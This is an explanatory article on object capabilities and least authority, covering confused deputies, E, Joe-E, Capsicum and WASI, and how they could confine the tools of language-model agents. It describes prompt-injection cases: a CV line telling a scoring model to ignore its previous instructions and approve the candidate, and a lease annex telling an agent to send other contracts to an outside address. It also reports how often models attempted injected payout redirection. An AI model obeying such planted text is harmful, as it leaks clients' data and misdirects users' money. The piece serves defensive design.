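# Object capabilities and least authority for the tools of language-model agents

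## What is a capability, and what problem does it solve?

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The resource can be a file, a network connection, a database record or another program. A program without the capability cannot reach the resource at all. On most computers, by contrast, a program names a file with a string of characters that anyone can type, and the operating system decides whether to open the file by checking the permissions of the user who started the program. Researchers have argued over the two designs since the 1960s. The debate is now relevant to agents built on language models, in which a model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, often with all the user's permissions.

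Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. They were designing a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system that many people's programs share. Each computation under the supervisor has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read it, read and write it, or execute it. The program refers to an entry by its position in the list. Because the supervisor keeps the list, a program cannot gain access to other objects by guessing positions, such as position seven in a list of six entries.

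### Names and references

The usual alternative is the access control list, which records for each file which users may do what. Heiser (2026), in *Object Capabilities*, writes the check as a short loop that goes through the list in order, stops at the first entry that covers the user and either grants or denies the action, and refuses if it reaches the end. Unix permission bits (read, write and execute, for the owner, a group and everyone else) are a compressed access control list. The check depends only on the user, the action and the file's list, not on which of the user's programs made the request or why.

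In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy one file to another, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. With `cp`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes the two file names as strings, and `cp` opens the files itself. Because the user might type any two names, `cp` must be able to open any file the user can open. With `cat`, the shell opens both files before `cat` starts and passes it two file descriptors, which are small numbers that stand for open files. `cat` then copies from one to the other without handling a file name.

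On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` also runs with all the user's power, but it doesn't need it. If you take that power away and leave only the two file descriptors, `cat` still works but `cp` fails. `cp` relies on ambient authority, which a program has because of the account it runs under and which lets it act on a resource just by naming it. Mainstream systems already use both ambient authority and capabilities, and Miller and Shapiro think that capability systems differ from them more by removing ambient authority than by elaborating capabilities. They prefer object capabilities, where a capability is an ordinary object reference in a program and the holder uses it by sending the object a message. Further rules govern how objects pass these references on.

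Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) argues that a system without ambient authority need not pester its users with permission prompts, and uses a word processor's Open File dialog as an example. The operating system usually provides this dialog already. Today the dialog returns the file's name as a string, and the word processor could pass a different string when it asks to open a file. If the dialog returned the open file instead, the user would click in the same places, and the click that designates the file (selects it) would also give the word processor access to that one document.

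Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. Permission is the right to invoke a resource directly. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, including effects through others that act on its requests. If Alice may read a password file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it without having permission. Under the rule of least authority, a program should get only the authority its task needs. This is therefore stricter than a rule about which files the program may open. Because of how Unix invokes `cp`, even the least authority it needs includes the user's entire file system.

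### The confused deputy

Besides excess power, a second problem arises when a program works for two parties at once. The standard example is a "nearly true story" from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, which was kept in a system directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they had the compiler write them to a file called STAT in SYSX and gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and supplied it as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the licence,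 and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The obvious repair is to change whose rights the operating system consults. There are only so many ways to do it:

| Rule for opening a file | Statistics to STAT | Debugging output to the customer's own file | Debugging output to BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Desired result* | *opens* | *opens* | *fails* |
| Customer's rights only | fails | opens | fails |
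| Compiler's licence only | opens | fails | opens |
| Either one suffices | opens | opens | opens |
| Both must agree | fails | fails | fails |

No rule of this kind can work, because STAT and BILL look the same to it: the licence covers both and the customer's rights cover neither. Tymshare could have narrowed the licence to STAT alone, which would have saved BILL. But a customer could then have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. Now the file, the compiler and the customer are all the same in the good case and the bad one. Only the purpose of the write differs, and a request to open a file by name doesn't include a purpose. (Later retellings, including the one by Habitat Chronicles, usually have the compiler write the billing file itself, which loses this detail.)

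Adding checks to the compiler doesn't solve the problem cleanly either. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write to SYSX, because the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some callers might have legitimate access to it. Refusing BILL by name protects only that file, and the programmers would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", selecting either its own authority or the customer's before opening a file. This fixed the original bug, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had to protect other things besides files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen boolean operators.

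With capabilities, the engineers give the compiler a reference to STAT, and the customer gives it a second reference for the debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. A customer who can't write to BILL has no reference to BILL to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name doesn't grant access to it.

### Whether access lists and capabilities are equivalent

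A long-standing objection is that capabilities and access lists differ only in how they record permissions. Butler Lampson's access matrix, from 1971, is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each resource, and in each cell what that subject may do with that resource. A column is the access list for one resource, and a row is one subject's list of capabilities. Since both are drawn from the same cells, the two systems would seem to express the same policies.

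Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), reply first that the matrix is a snapshot that leaves out who may change a cell, although a system's security depends on how the cells can change. Lampson suggested such rules, but most people learned the static table. Their second point, which seems stronger, is that an access list is kept with the file and refers to users, so programs need a separate way to refer to the file, which means a shared set of names. A capability is kept with the program and points to the file, so one reference can both identify the file and grant access to it. They call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

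The rest of Miller and colleagues' case is about practice. Access-list systems tend to treat a whole user account as one subject, while capability systems treat each running program or object separately. Lampson's scheme allowed finer subjects, as they acknowledge, and phone operating systems now commonly give each app its own identity. This closes some of the gap in granularity but doesn't change how programs name resources.

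In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally compared access control with capabilities in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a tiny programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's rights when it writes to a location, while the capability rules prevent a program from ever obtaining a write reference that it has no right to use. They proved that the access-control rules permit everything the capability rules permit, as well as some programs that the capability rules halt, such as one that stores a forbidden reference without writing through it. The theorem concerns idealised systems, whose capability rules consult an explicit policy at every step, as many real capability systems don't. It does, however, refute equivalence for systems in which holding a reference always brings the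 right to use it.

The same paper describes a limit to Hardy's remedy. Rajani and colleagues count a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to alter, the attacker either has no influence on the final value or could have written that value directly. Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, where the attacker picks the location, but not an attack in which the deputy properly holds the reference and the attacker picks the value. For example, a privileged program might copy text from a place that the attacker can write to into a place that the attacker can't. Capabilities alone rule out every attack only if privileged code never gets a reference to the locations at risk, and Rajani and colleagues concede that a language with that restriction is useless for almost all practical purposes.

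### How an agent comes to be a deputy

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. In one example, the model calls the tool `shell` with two arguments, the command `cat README.md` and a directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

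The model only emits text. The harness acts on that text, including opening any files, with whatever rights the harness has. In the same way, `cp` receives file names as strings and opens the files with the rights it runs with.

Tool results enter the same prompt as the user's request, so an agent can take text in the material it reads as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by using queries that keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far,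 wherever the text came from. Training and careful marking of untrusted passages make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will eliminate the problem, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose possible actions other software must limit.

The parallel with Tymshare is close. The user's credentials take the place of the compiler's licence, and a sentence in a document takes the place of the file name BILL. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an email inbox is both a resource the agent has rights over and a place where strangers can leave instructions for it.

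The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. Hardy's customer controlled only the output file name, in a program whose steps were fixed, while whoever writes an injected document may influence which tools the agent runs, in what order and with which arguments. Tool calls also carry no label to show whether they stem from the user's request or from text in an attachment.

Common software does little to catch such calls. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. (In that title, "capability" means a tool available to the agent, not a reference in Dennis and Van Horn's sense.) All three limit which tools the model can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are ones the user or operator would allow. Developers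 can add their own check. In a demonstration against a mock payment system, LangChain's standard code ran a call that switched a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the account number had the right format.

Models vary widely in how often they emit such calls. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, and newer models may well do better. Whatever the rate, the toolkit runs a bad call once a model emits it.

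### One contract and one summary

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to summarise one contract, `contracts/lease.txt`, and save the summary as `summaries/lease.md`. The agent runs on her laptop under her account, with tools to read and write files, run shell commands and fetch web pages.

| | What the task needs | What the agent has under ambient authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The one contract | Every file she can read, including other clients' contracts and saved passwords |
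| Writing | The one summary file | Every file she can change or delete |
| Running programs | Nothing | Any program on the laptop, and any script the agent writes |
| Network | Nothing for the tools; the harness needs its link to the model | Any address the laptop can reach, and any service that accepts her stored credentials |

The other side drafted the lease, and an annex contains an instruction for any software reviewing the document to gather the rest of the `contracts` folder and send it to a web address for "cross-checking". When the agent reads the lease, the instruction enters the prompt. If the model complies, it makes calls to list the folder, read the files, and send their contents to that address. The operating system allows every call, because the lawyer is permitted to read her own files and use her own network connection.

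Now suppose the tools hold only two capabilities, one to read the lease and one to write the summary. The annex can still name the other contracts, but the tools can't use those names to open them, and they have no connection over which to send anything. The drafter can still use the annex to request a summary that leaves out the penalty clause. This is the attack on the value that Rajani and colleagues describe, and it uses the write capability, which the agent needs for its task.

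## How does an object-capability language such as E control who can do what?

Objects in an object-oriented program already hold references to one another, and an object-capability language controls access entirely through those references. E, the best-known language of this kind, began at a company called Electric Communities and became open source when the company's business plans changed. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), sets out the model behind E.

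In this model, an object is code plus state, and the state consists of references to other objects. An object can affect anything outside itself only by sending a message on a reference it holds. For instance, `log.append("started")` sends the message `append`, with the text "started", on the reference `log`. Messages can carry references as well as text. The disk, the screen and the network are also represented as objects, so every effect on the outside world requires a message.

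The language can't control access to plain data, such as numbers and text, by withholding references, because code that can work out a number has that number, even if it is someone's private key. But data gives code only information. Code that has the text `contracts/lease.txt` can't use it to open a file unless it also holds a reference to a folder in which to look it up.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

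In a program with three objects (a launcher, a summariser and a log), the summariser can get a reference to the log in only four ways.

| Way | Situation beforehand | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | All three objects exist when the analysis begins | The summariser already holds the reference |
| Parenthood | The summariser exists and the log doesn't | The summariser runs `log = new Log()` and holds the only reference to the new log |
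| Endowment | The launcher holds the log and the summariser doesn't exist | The launcher runs `summariser = new Summariser(log)`, so the summariser starts with the reference |
| Introduction | The launcher holds references to both | The launcher runs `summariser.use(log)`, and the message carries the reference |

The list is complete because only assignment, creating an object and sending a message can change which objects refer to which. An object can drop or rearrange its references by assignment, but it can't gain one. Creation accounts for parenthood and endowment, and messages account for introduction.

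The launcher can introduce the other two objects only if it already holds references to both and its code sends one of those references to the other object. If no object holds references into two separate parts of a program, nothing can ever connect them. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity", and proofs that a group of programs can't increase its own authority start from this principle.

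### What a language has to give up

These rules do little to limit access if a program can get a reference in any other way, and most languages offer several. In C++, a program can forge a reference by guessing an address and turning that integer into a pointer. Java and Smalltalk have global variables that any code can change, so two objects can pass references through them without having been introduced. Java's standard library also lets any code call `new File("contracts/lease.txt")` and get an object for the file of that name, which is ambient authority inside the language.

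E blocks the last route to outside access when it loads new code. The caller supplies the code together with a table that gives a reference for each outside name the code uses. If the table has no entry for the network, the code cannot access the network. Miller calls this loader isolation, and calls names that work whatever the caller puts in the table "magic names". Java lacks this isolation because some of its system classes have magic names and give access to outside resources. E's own loader recognises a few magic names, such as `true` and `throw`. Miller counts these as violations too, but mostly harmless ones because they carry no authority.

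Joe-E takes the opposite route: its designers started from Java and removed things. As Mettler, Wagner and Close, in *Joe-E*, explain, every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that also passes a verifier, so programmers can keep their usual compiler and tools. The main restrictions show how many separate holes a popular language can have:

| Java feature | Problem | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
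| Native methods, which run code from outside Java | They can break memory safety and forge references | Programs can't define them |
| Static fields, which belong to no single object | All code can share them | They must be constant, along with everything they refer to |
| Reflection, by which a program inspects objects | It can expose an object's private state | Code can't switch off the privacy checks |
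| `new File(name)` | It reaches any file from a string | Code must start from a file or folder object it already holds |
| `getParentFile()` | It climbs from one file to the root of the disk | Unavailable |
| Exceptions, which report errors to callers | They can carry a private reference out to a caller | They must be immutable |

The hardest part is deciding which methods in the library's classes are safe, which capability programmers call taming. For example, one Java constructor that appears to narrow access safely takes a folder object and a file name. If the folder is `null`, Java treats the name as a path from the root of the disk and can return any file. Joe-E therefore hides this constructor and supplies a version that checks for `null` first. Mettler and colleagues call the difficulty of taming a substantial weakness of their approach. An earlier security review of software written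 in E found unsafe methods that E's taming had mistakenly allowed.

An object-capability language lets a reviewer check a security property by reading much less code. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a ten-line log class that keeps its contents in a private field and has one method for adding text. In Joe-E, those lines are enough to show that no other code can erase an entry. In Java, the reviewer would have to read the entire program to rule out erasure through reflection or native methods.

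The Joe-E team used the language for Waterken, a server that runs web applications whose developers don't trust one another. Waterken has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of unrestricted Java, and the Java part still needs full review. So the approach works at a realistic size, but mainly for new code, since most existing Java won't pass Joe-E's verifier. Joe-E also doesn't limit processor time or memory, so untrusted code can still tie up the machine.

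### Permission and authority

One object can act through another, so a list of who holds which references doesn't fully show who can do what. Suppose an indexer object holds a reference to the lawyer's `summaries` folder. Its only method, `add_line(text)`, adds a line to the file `index.txt` in that folder. The summariser holds a reference to the indexer but none to the folder. The summariser therefore has no permission on `index.txt`, but it has authority to add lines to the file, because the indexer adds one whenever it receives an `add_line` message.

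A reviewer who wants to know which files the summariser could ever change has three options. The quickest is to look at current permissions, but this misses the index. Tracing every chain of references misses nothing, but it leads from the summariser through the indexer to the whole folder, and so raises a false alarm about every summary in it. The third option is to read the indexer's code and count only the effects that the code allows, which gives the right answer. Miller expresses the relation between these with sets of possible accesses:

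EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA, or eventual authority, is the set of accesses that programs will actually end up with. Nobody can compute EA in general, because it depends on everything the programs will do. TA is an upper bound on EA found by tracing references alone. BA is a tighter upper bound that also uses the known behaviour of some objects. Any access missing from BA is also missing from EA, so a reviewer can safely rule it out.

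### Wrappers

The indexer gives out less power than it holds, and programmers build finer controls the same way. *Protection in Programming Languages* (Morris, 1973) described the basic method, which is to keep the real object private inside a procedure and hand out the procedure instead. In the pseudocode below, `object:` creates an object and lists the messages it accepts.

```
def read_only(file):
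    return object:
        read():  return file.read()
```

Whoever holds the resulting object can send it `read` but can't use it to write to the file, because it has no `write` method and keeps its reference to `file` in its private state. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one in this way is called attenuation, and it needs no help from the operating system or an administrator.

A read-only wrapper for a folder does not protect the files inside if reading the folder returns ordinary, writable file objects. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) stated the exact condition in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*: whatever the wrapper lets a caller read must itself be safe to share with untrusted code. This is always true of text but not always of references.

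They also proved that if a program gives untrusted code only values that are safe in this sense, the untrusted code can't break the program's internal invariants. The proof assistant Coq checked every step. The theorem applies to a small model language, so a programmer using E or Joe-E still has to trust the language's compiler and libraries. The same work includes checked specifications for caretakers, membranes and sealed boxes.

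### The caretaker and the claim that capabilities can't be revoked

A plain reference gives full access for as long as its holder keeps it. The holder can also pass on copies, and no central list records where they went. Critics have long concluded that nobody can take a capability back, and Miller cites a formal analysis from as late as 2001 that reached this conclusion. Yet David Redell had published a solution, the caretaker, in 1974:

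```
def make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    caretaker = object:
        any message m:
            if enabled:  return target.send(m)
            else:        fail "revoked"
    gate = object:
        disable():  enabled = false
    return caretaker, gate
```

The launcher gives the summariser the caretaker and keeps the gate. While `enabled` is true, the caretaker forwards every message to the target, so the summariser can use it like the target. Once the launcher calls `gate.disable()`, every message sent through the caretaker fails. If the summariser has passed the caretaker to other objects, they lose access at the same moment, because they all hold references to the same caretaker.

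The impossibility proofs went wrong because they were based only on permissions. The summariser never had permission to use the target directly, but it did have permission to use the caretaker. When the launcher disables the gate, the summariser keeps that permission but loses its authority over the target, so the change doesn't show up in an analysis of permissions.

The critics are right that if the launcher hands out a bare reference to the target, it can't revoke access later, so it has to plan for revocation when it first grants access. Caretakers also make some audits harder. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a given resource. Such a list would omit the summariser, which reaches the target only through a caretaker. Miller points out that careful programmers would make the list useless by restricting access in this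 way, even with no intent to deceive. The officer would need to know how the caretaker behaves.

### The membrane

A caretaker protects only the reference it wraps. Suppose the launcher wraps a folder, and the summariser sends it the message `file("lease.txt")`. The folder returns a plain reference to the file, which still works after the launcher revokes the folder. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it:

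```
def make_membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    def wrap(x):
        if x is plain data:  return x
        return object:
            any message m with arguments args:
                if not enabled:  fail "revoked"
                safe_args = [wrap(a) for a in args]
                return wrap(x.send(m, safe_args))
    gate = object:
        disable():  enabled = false
    return wrap(target), gate
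```

The summariser now gets a wrapped file from the wrapped folder, and both depend on the same `enabled` variable, so the launcher can cut off everything at once without knowing which files the summariser opened. The membrane also wraps arguments, because the summariser might otherwise pass the folder an object of its own, and the folder might give that object an unwrapped reference.

Plain data goes through unwrapped. If the summariser has already read the lease, revocation stops it from reading the file again but can't remove the text from its memory.

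### Sealed boxes

Sometimes a capability has to travel through code that shouldn't be able to use it. Morris proposed a function that creates a matching pair of operations, `seal` and `unseal`:

```
seal, unseal = make_seal()
box = seal(lease)
unseal(box)      # returns lease; fails on anything seal didn't make
```

A messenger object can store a sealed box or pass it on, but cannot look inside without the matching `unseal`. Successfully unsealing a box also proves that it was sealed with the matching `seal`. In Morris's example, a library represents an interval as two numbers, the smaller one first, and seals each interval it creates. When a caller hands one back, the library unseals it and can rely on the order of the numbers without checking again.

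A program can publish either half of the pair. If it publishes `seal` and keeps `unseal`, anyone can send it a box that only the program can open, much as with public-key encryption. If it publishes `unseal` and keeps `seal`, anyone can open the boxes and know the program made them, as with a digital signature. This needs no cryptography, because the language already prevents forged references. The Spritely Institute's *Sealers*, the manual for a current library of this kind, describes a third capability, the brand check. An object that holds only the brand check can confirm where a box came from but can't open it or make a new one.

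### The contract and the summary in capability style

An agent's file-reading tool typically takes a name and opens it with the user's rights:

```
read_file(name):  return open(name).read()
```

In an object-capability language, the lawyer's launcher would choose the two files before the agent starts. `write_only` is a wrapper like `read_only`, but accepts only `write`.

```
# The launcher, which holds the lawyer's two folders
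lease = read_only(contracts.file("lease.txt"))
summary, gate = make_caretaker(write_only(summaries.file("lease.md")))
tools = load(tool_code, {lease, summary})
run_agent(model, tools)
gate.disable()

# tool_code
object:
    read_contract():     return lease.read()
    save_summary(text):  summary.write(text)
```

Neither tool takes a file name, so text in the annex can't direct either one to another client's contract. The launcher uses names to find the two files, but the model can't influence that step. When the agent finishes, the launcher disables the gate, so any code that kept a copy of `summary` can no longer change the file.

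To confirm that the other contracts are out of reach, a reviewer reads the launcher, the wrappers and the harness function `run_agent`, which keeps the connection to the model. The reviewer also has to trust the language and its loader, but can skip `tool_code`, which would have only the same two references even if an attacker had written it. In ordinary Python, the reviewer would have no such assurance, because any code can call `open`.

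### CapDesk and Polaris

In the early 2000s, Marc Stiegler applied these ideas to desktop computers as the main developer of CapDesk, a desktop written in E for applications also written in E. When the user double-clicks a document, drags it onto an application or picks it in a file dialog, CapDesk sends the application a reference to that document. An application can in turn pass only part of its authority to each of its components. An email program, for example, can run its mathematics library without giving it access to the address book.

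Miller acknowledges that CapDesk itself runs with all the user's authority, so a flaw in CapDesk exposes everything. The team also built a web browser, the DarpaBrowser, to show that a malicious component for displaying pages could do little harm. Outside reviewers found many vulnerabilities in it, and Miller calls it a proof of concept, not yet a practical browser.

Polaris was designed for existing Windows XP programs because few people were going to give up Excel for applications written in E. Excel opens files by name, like `cp`, and can't work from references alone. *Polaris* (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues, 2006) describes how the system starts such a program in a separate Windows account with very few rights. When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet, Polaris copies it to a folder that this account can use, and a small synchroniser program copies changes back to the original. The restricted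 account therefore has authority to change the original through the synchroniser, but no permission to change it directly. That authority ends when the synchroniser stops, much as it does with a caretaker.

About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and some outside the company used the first version from June 2005. Most barely noticed it, and one executive worked with it for several days before the developers told him it was there. Viruses ran in some of the protected programs, but users reported damage only inside the restricted accounts. The trial was small and the developers ran it themselves, so it is better evidence that the approach is usable than that it withstands a determined attacker.

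The trial also showed that Polaris worked much better with some programs than with others. Many games and the encryption program PGP wouldn't run under it, and spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets worked badly. Polaris couldn't divide authority inside Excel, so every macro had all the access Excel had. The second version, from June 2006, still didn't restrict the network, so a virus in an open document could send the document's contents to anyone.

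## How do Capsicum and WASI confine ordinary programs?

Polaris had to copy files back and forth because Excel, like most software, opens files by name and relies on having the user's rights. Capsicum and WASI are later attempts to confine such software without a new programming language. Capsicum adds capabilities to the kernel, the core of a Unix operating system, and lets a running program give up its ambient authority. WASI (the WebAssembly System Interface) is for programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. These programs start with no outside access, and the host that runs them grants access piece by piece.

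### Giving up global names

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) builds on file descriptors, like the two that the shell passes to `cat`. A descriptor is already close to a capability, because a program can't forge one but can pass one to a child process or send it to another program. But an ordinary descriptor carries too many rights. A program that opened a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permission bits. Capsicum therefore gives each descriptor a list of allowed rights, chosen from about 60 such as read, write and seek. A program can derive a narrower descriptor from a wider one but not the reverse, so the kernel attenuates rights as a wrapper object does in E.

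A program confines itself in four steps:

1. It opens the files, devices and connections it will need, using the user's rights.
2. It limits the rights on each descriptor.
3. It calls `cap_enter`, which puts the process into capability mode. Child processes inherit this mode, and no call reverses it.
4. It does the risky work with the descriptors it still holds.

In capability mode, the kernel stops the process from using global namespaces, which are sets of names that work for every program on the machine. These names resemble Miller's magic names. The process can't open `/etc/passwd`, signal another process by its number, or connect to a network address. Of roughly 3,000 system settings that programs can normally look up, about 30 remain available.

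Some uses of global names are easy to miss. The system call `fexecve` runs a program from a descriptor, but the kernel may still open a path, because the program file contains the path of the linker that loads it. Watson and colleagues therefore blocked global paths inside the single kernel function that looks up all paths. They also made the required rights a parameter of the function that converts every descriptor number into an open file, so the compiler reported any code that left them out. This helps achieve complete mediation, which means that every protected effect passes through the check.

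### Paths inside a directory

Many programs can't list in advance every file they will need. Capsicum lets them hold a descriptor for a directory and open files relative to it. If descriptor 4 stands for `/lib`, the results are:

```
openat(4, "libc.so.7")        # succeeds
openat(4, "../etc/passwd")    # fails
openat(4, "/etc/passwd")      # fails
```

The name `..` means the parent directory. If it worked normally, a program could climb from any directory to the root of the disk, so one directory descriptor would give access to everything. *Dot Dot Considered Harmful* explains why Google's operating system Fuchsia dropped the usual behaviour. It also criticises the older Unix remedy, `chroot`, which changes the root directory for a whole program and can't set a different limit for each descriptor.

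Capsicum's designers refused every path containing `..`, after considering subtler defences and judging them riskier. Blocking `..` only at the top of the granted directory is not enough. Suppose a program holds descriptors for `/work/a` and `/work/b`, and looks up `sub/../../secret` from `/work/a`. Once the lookup has entered `sub`, another part of the program moves `sub` into `/work/b`. The first `..` now leads to `/work/b` and the second to `/work`, outside both granted directories. The check at the top of `/work/a` doesn't stop the lookup because the lookup never passes through it.

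WASI permits `..` in a path as long as the path never leaves the directory. A path that leaves and comes back fails, because success would reveal which directories exist outside. WASI's rules let a host enforce this by following the path one name at a time and keeping its own list of the names it has followed. At `..`, the host removes the last name from the list instead of asking the filesystem for the parent. If the list is already empty, the lookup fails. The host applies the same rules to symbolic links, which are files that point to other paths. It checks a link each time a program uses it, because checking only when the link is created would miss later changes.

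### What the changes cost

The network monitor tcpdump was the easiest program to convert. It opens a capture device, then loops over incoming packets, parsing and printing them. The parsing code had a long history of vulnerabilities. Two added lines put the program into capability mode just before the loop, but its remaining descriptors still let it read the user's terminal, including key presses. Restricting what it could do with the standard descriptors brought the change to about ten lines. Tcpdump could then check the status of its input but not read it. It could still write to its two outputs, and its use of the capture device had no further limits.

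Capability mode broke one feature of tcpdump, the conversion of addresses into host names. The C library opens a configuration file at the first lookup, but tcpdump was already in capability mode by then and could not open it. Watson and colleagues fixed this by switching to a resolver that sends each query to a separate program on the same machine.

The compression program gzip took more work because it opens files and compresses them in the same process. Capsicum's developers split it into two processes. One opens the files with the user's rights and passes the input and output descriptors to the other, which compresses the data in a sandbox. This added 409 lines, about 16% of the program, mostly to package messages between the two processes. The new version was surprisingly fast at first because the developers had forgotten to pass on the compression level, a global variable, so the sandboxed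 process used the wrong algorithm. The compiler couldn't detect the mistake because both processes defined the variable correctly.

Google's Chromium browser needed only about 100 extra lines out of 4.3 million, because it already displayed web pages in separate processes designed for sandboxing. Watson and colleagues compared this with the browser's other sandboxes at the time:

| System and mechanism | Lines of code | What a sandboxed process could still reach |
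|---|---|---|
| Windows, access lists | 22,350 | Network servers and some USB sticks |
| Linux, `chroot` | 605 | The network and shared memory |
| Linux, seccomp | 11,301 | Any file, for reading |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 | All files in `/etc`, for reading, and the terminal |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Some parts of the filesystem, such as font directories |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | About 100 | Whatever its descriptors allowed |

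The figures come from Capsicum's designers and describe Chromium in 2010, but they suggest that much of the effort in sandboxing a program goes into working around an operating system that wasn't built for it. For example, most of the Windows sandbox code forwarded legitimate requests to a trusted process.

The slowdown was small. Operations on a wrapped descriptor took about 0.06 microseconds longer, or about 10% for the calls affected most. Starting the sandboxed gzip took an extra 2.37 milliseconds regardless of file size, and for files of about 512 kilobytes the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions performed within 5% of each other.

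### WebAssembly isolation

A WebAssembly program, or module, runs inside another program called a runtime. The module has its own block of memory, and its pointers are offsets into that block. The *Security* documentation for Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, explains that every memory access must stay within the block's bounds. Return addresses lie outside the block, where the module can't overwrite them. The module can't make system calls, and it affects the outside world only through functions it imports from the host.

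A WebAssembly module's imports do the same job as the table that E's loader takes for resolving outside names, but they work even for code written in C. A C program can still turn an integer into a pointer, but that pointer can only address the module's own memory.

The sandbox protects the host from the module but does much less to protect the module from its own bugs. WebAssembly's *Security* acknowledges that a bug can overwrite neighbouring objects in a module's memory. An attacker who takes over a file parser through such a bug can use any function the module imports. Timing attacks also remain possible, and researchers are still working on defences against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors execute instructions ahead of time.

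### Directories and handles in WASI

WASI standardises the functions that hosts supply. In version 0.1, the host opens certain directories before the module starts and gives the module a number for each one. Wasmtime's *Additional background on Capabilities* points out that a module can make up any number but cannot access the table that determines what the numbers refer to. Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor used the same arrangement in 1966.

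WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, introduced components, which are WebAssembly programs with typed interfaces. A component imports files, network access, environment variables, clocks and random numbers separately. According to WASI's *Security*, a reviewer can read the list of imports from the component's binary without running it. Capsicum has no equivalent list because its restrictions are part of each program's code, and its designers concede that this leaves no separate policy to analyse.

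Components also use handles, which refer to particular resources such as an open file. Under WASI's design principles, a component can obtain a handle to an existing resource only if another component passes it the handle. In the object-capability model, this is called introduction, and it works between components written in different languages.

WASI 0.3.0 came out on June 11, 2026, and WASI's *Releases* lists 0.3 as the current stable version. Most language toolchains still target 0.2. The main purpose of 0.3 was to let components wait for slow operations without blocking one another, but it also changed how they use the network. The Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3*, a guide from the organisation behind Wasmtime, gives both versions of the function that opens a connection. Without their return types, they are:

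```
// WASI 0.2
start-connect: func(network: borrow<network>,
                    remote-address: ip-socket-address)

// WASI 0.3
connect: async func(remote-address: ip-socket-address)
```

In WASI 0.2, a component had to present a network handle along with the address. In principle, a host could issue one handle for a company's internal servers and another for the public internet, and a component serving two parties could choose the right one for each request. But the Wasmtime runtime checks permissions against settings for the whole component, so a comment in its source code calls the handle "just a placeholder". Version 0.3 removes the handle, and the host grants network access to the component as a whole.

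The change therefore removed no working protection in Wasmtime, but it did separate designation from authority. An address is plain data, and a component with network access can connect to any allowed address by naming it. This is ambient authority on a small scale, and a component that connects to servers for two customers could become a confused deputy, much as Hardy's compiler did. A developer can avoid this by using a separate component for each customer, each with its own network import.

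### One tool in both systems

Suppose the lawyer's file tool is an ordinary program that the harness starts as a separate process. It receives requests on standard input and replies on standard output. It needs the following access:

| Need | Capsicum descriptor and rights | WASI import |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the harness | 0: read, seek | `wasi:cli/stdin` |
| Replies | 1: write, seek | `wasi:cli/stdout` |
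| Error messages | 2: write, seek | `wasi:cli/stderr` |
| The lease | 3, for `lease.txt`: read, seek | `wasi:filesystem`, with a read-only directory containing a copy of the lease |
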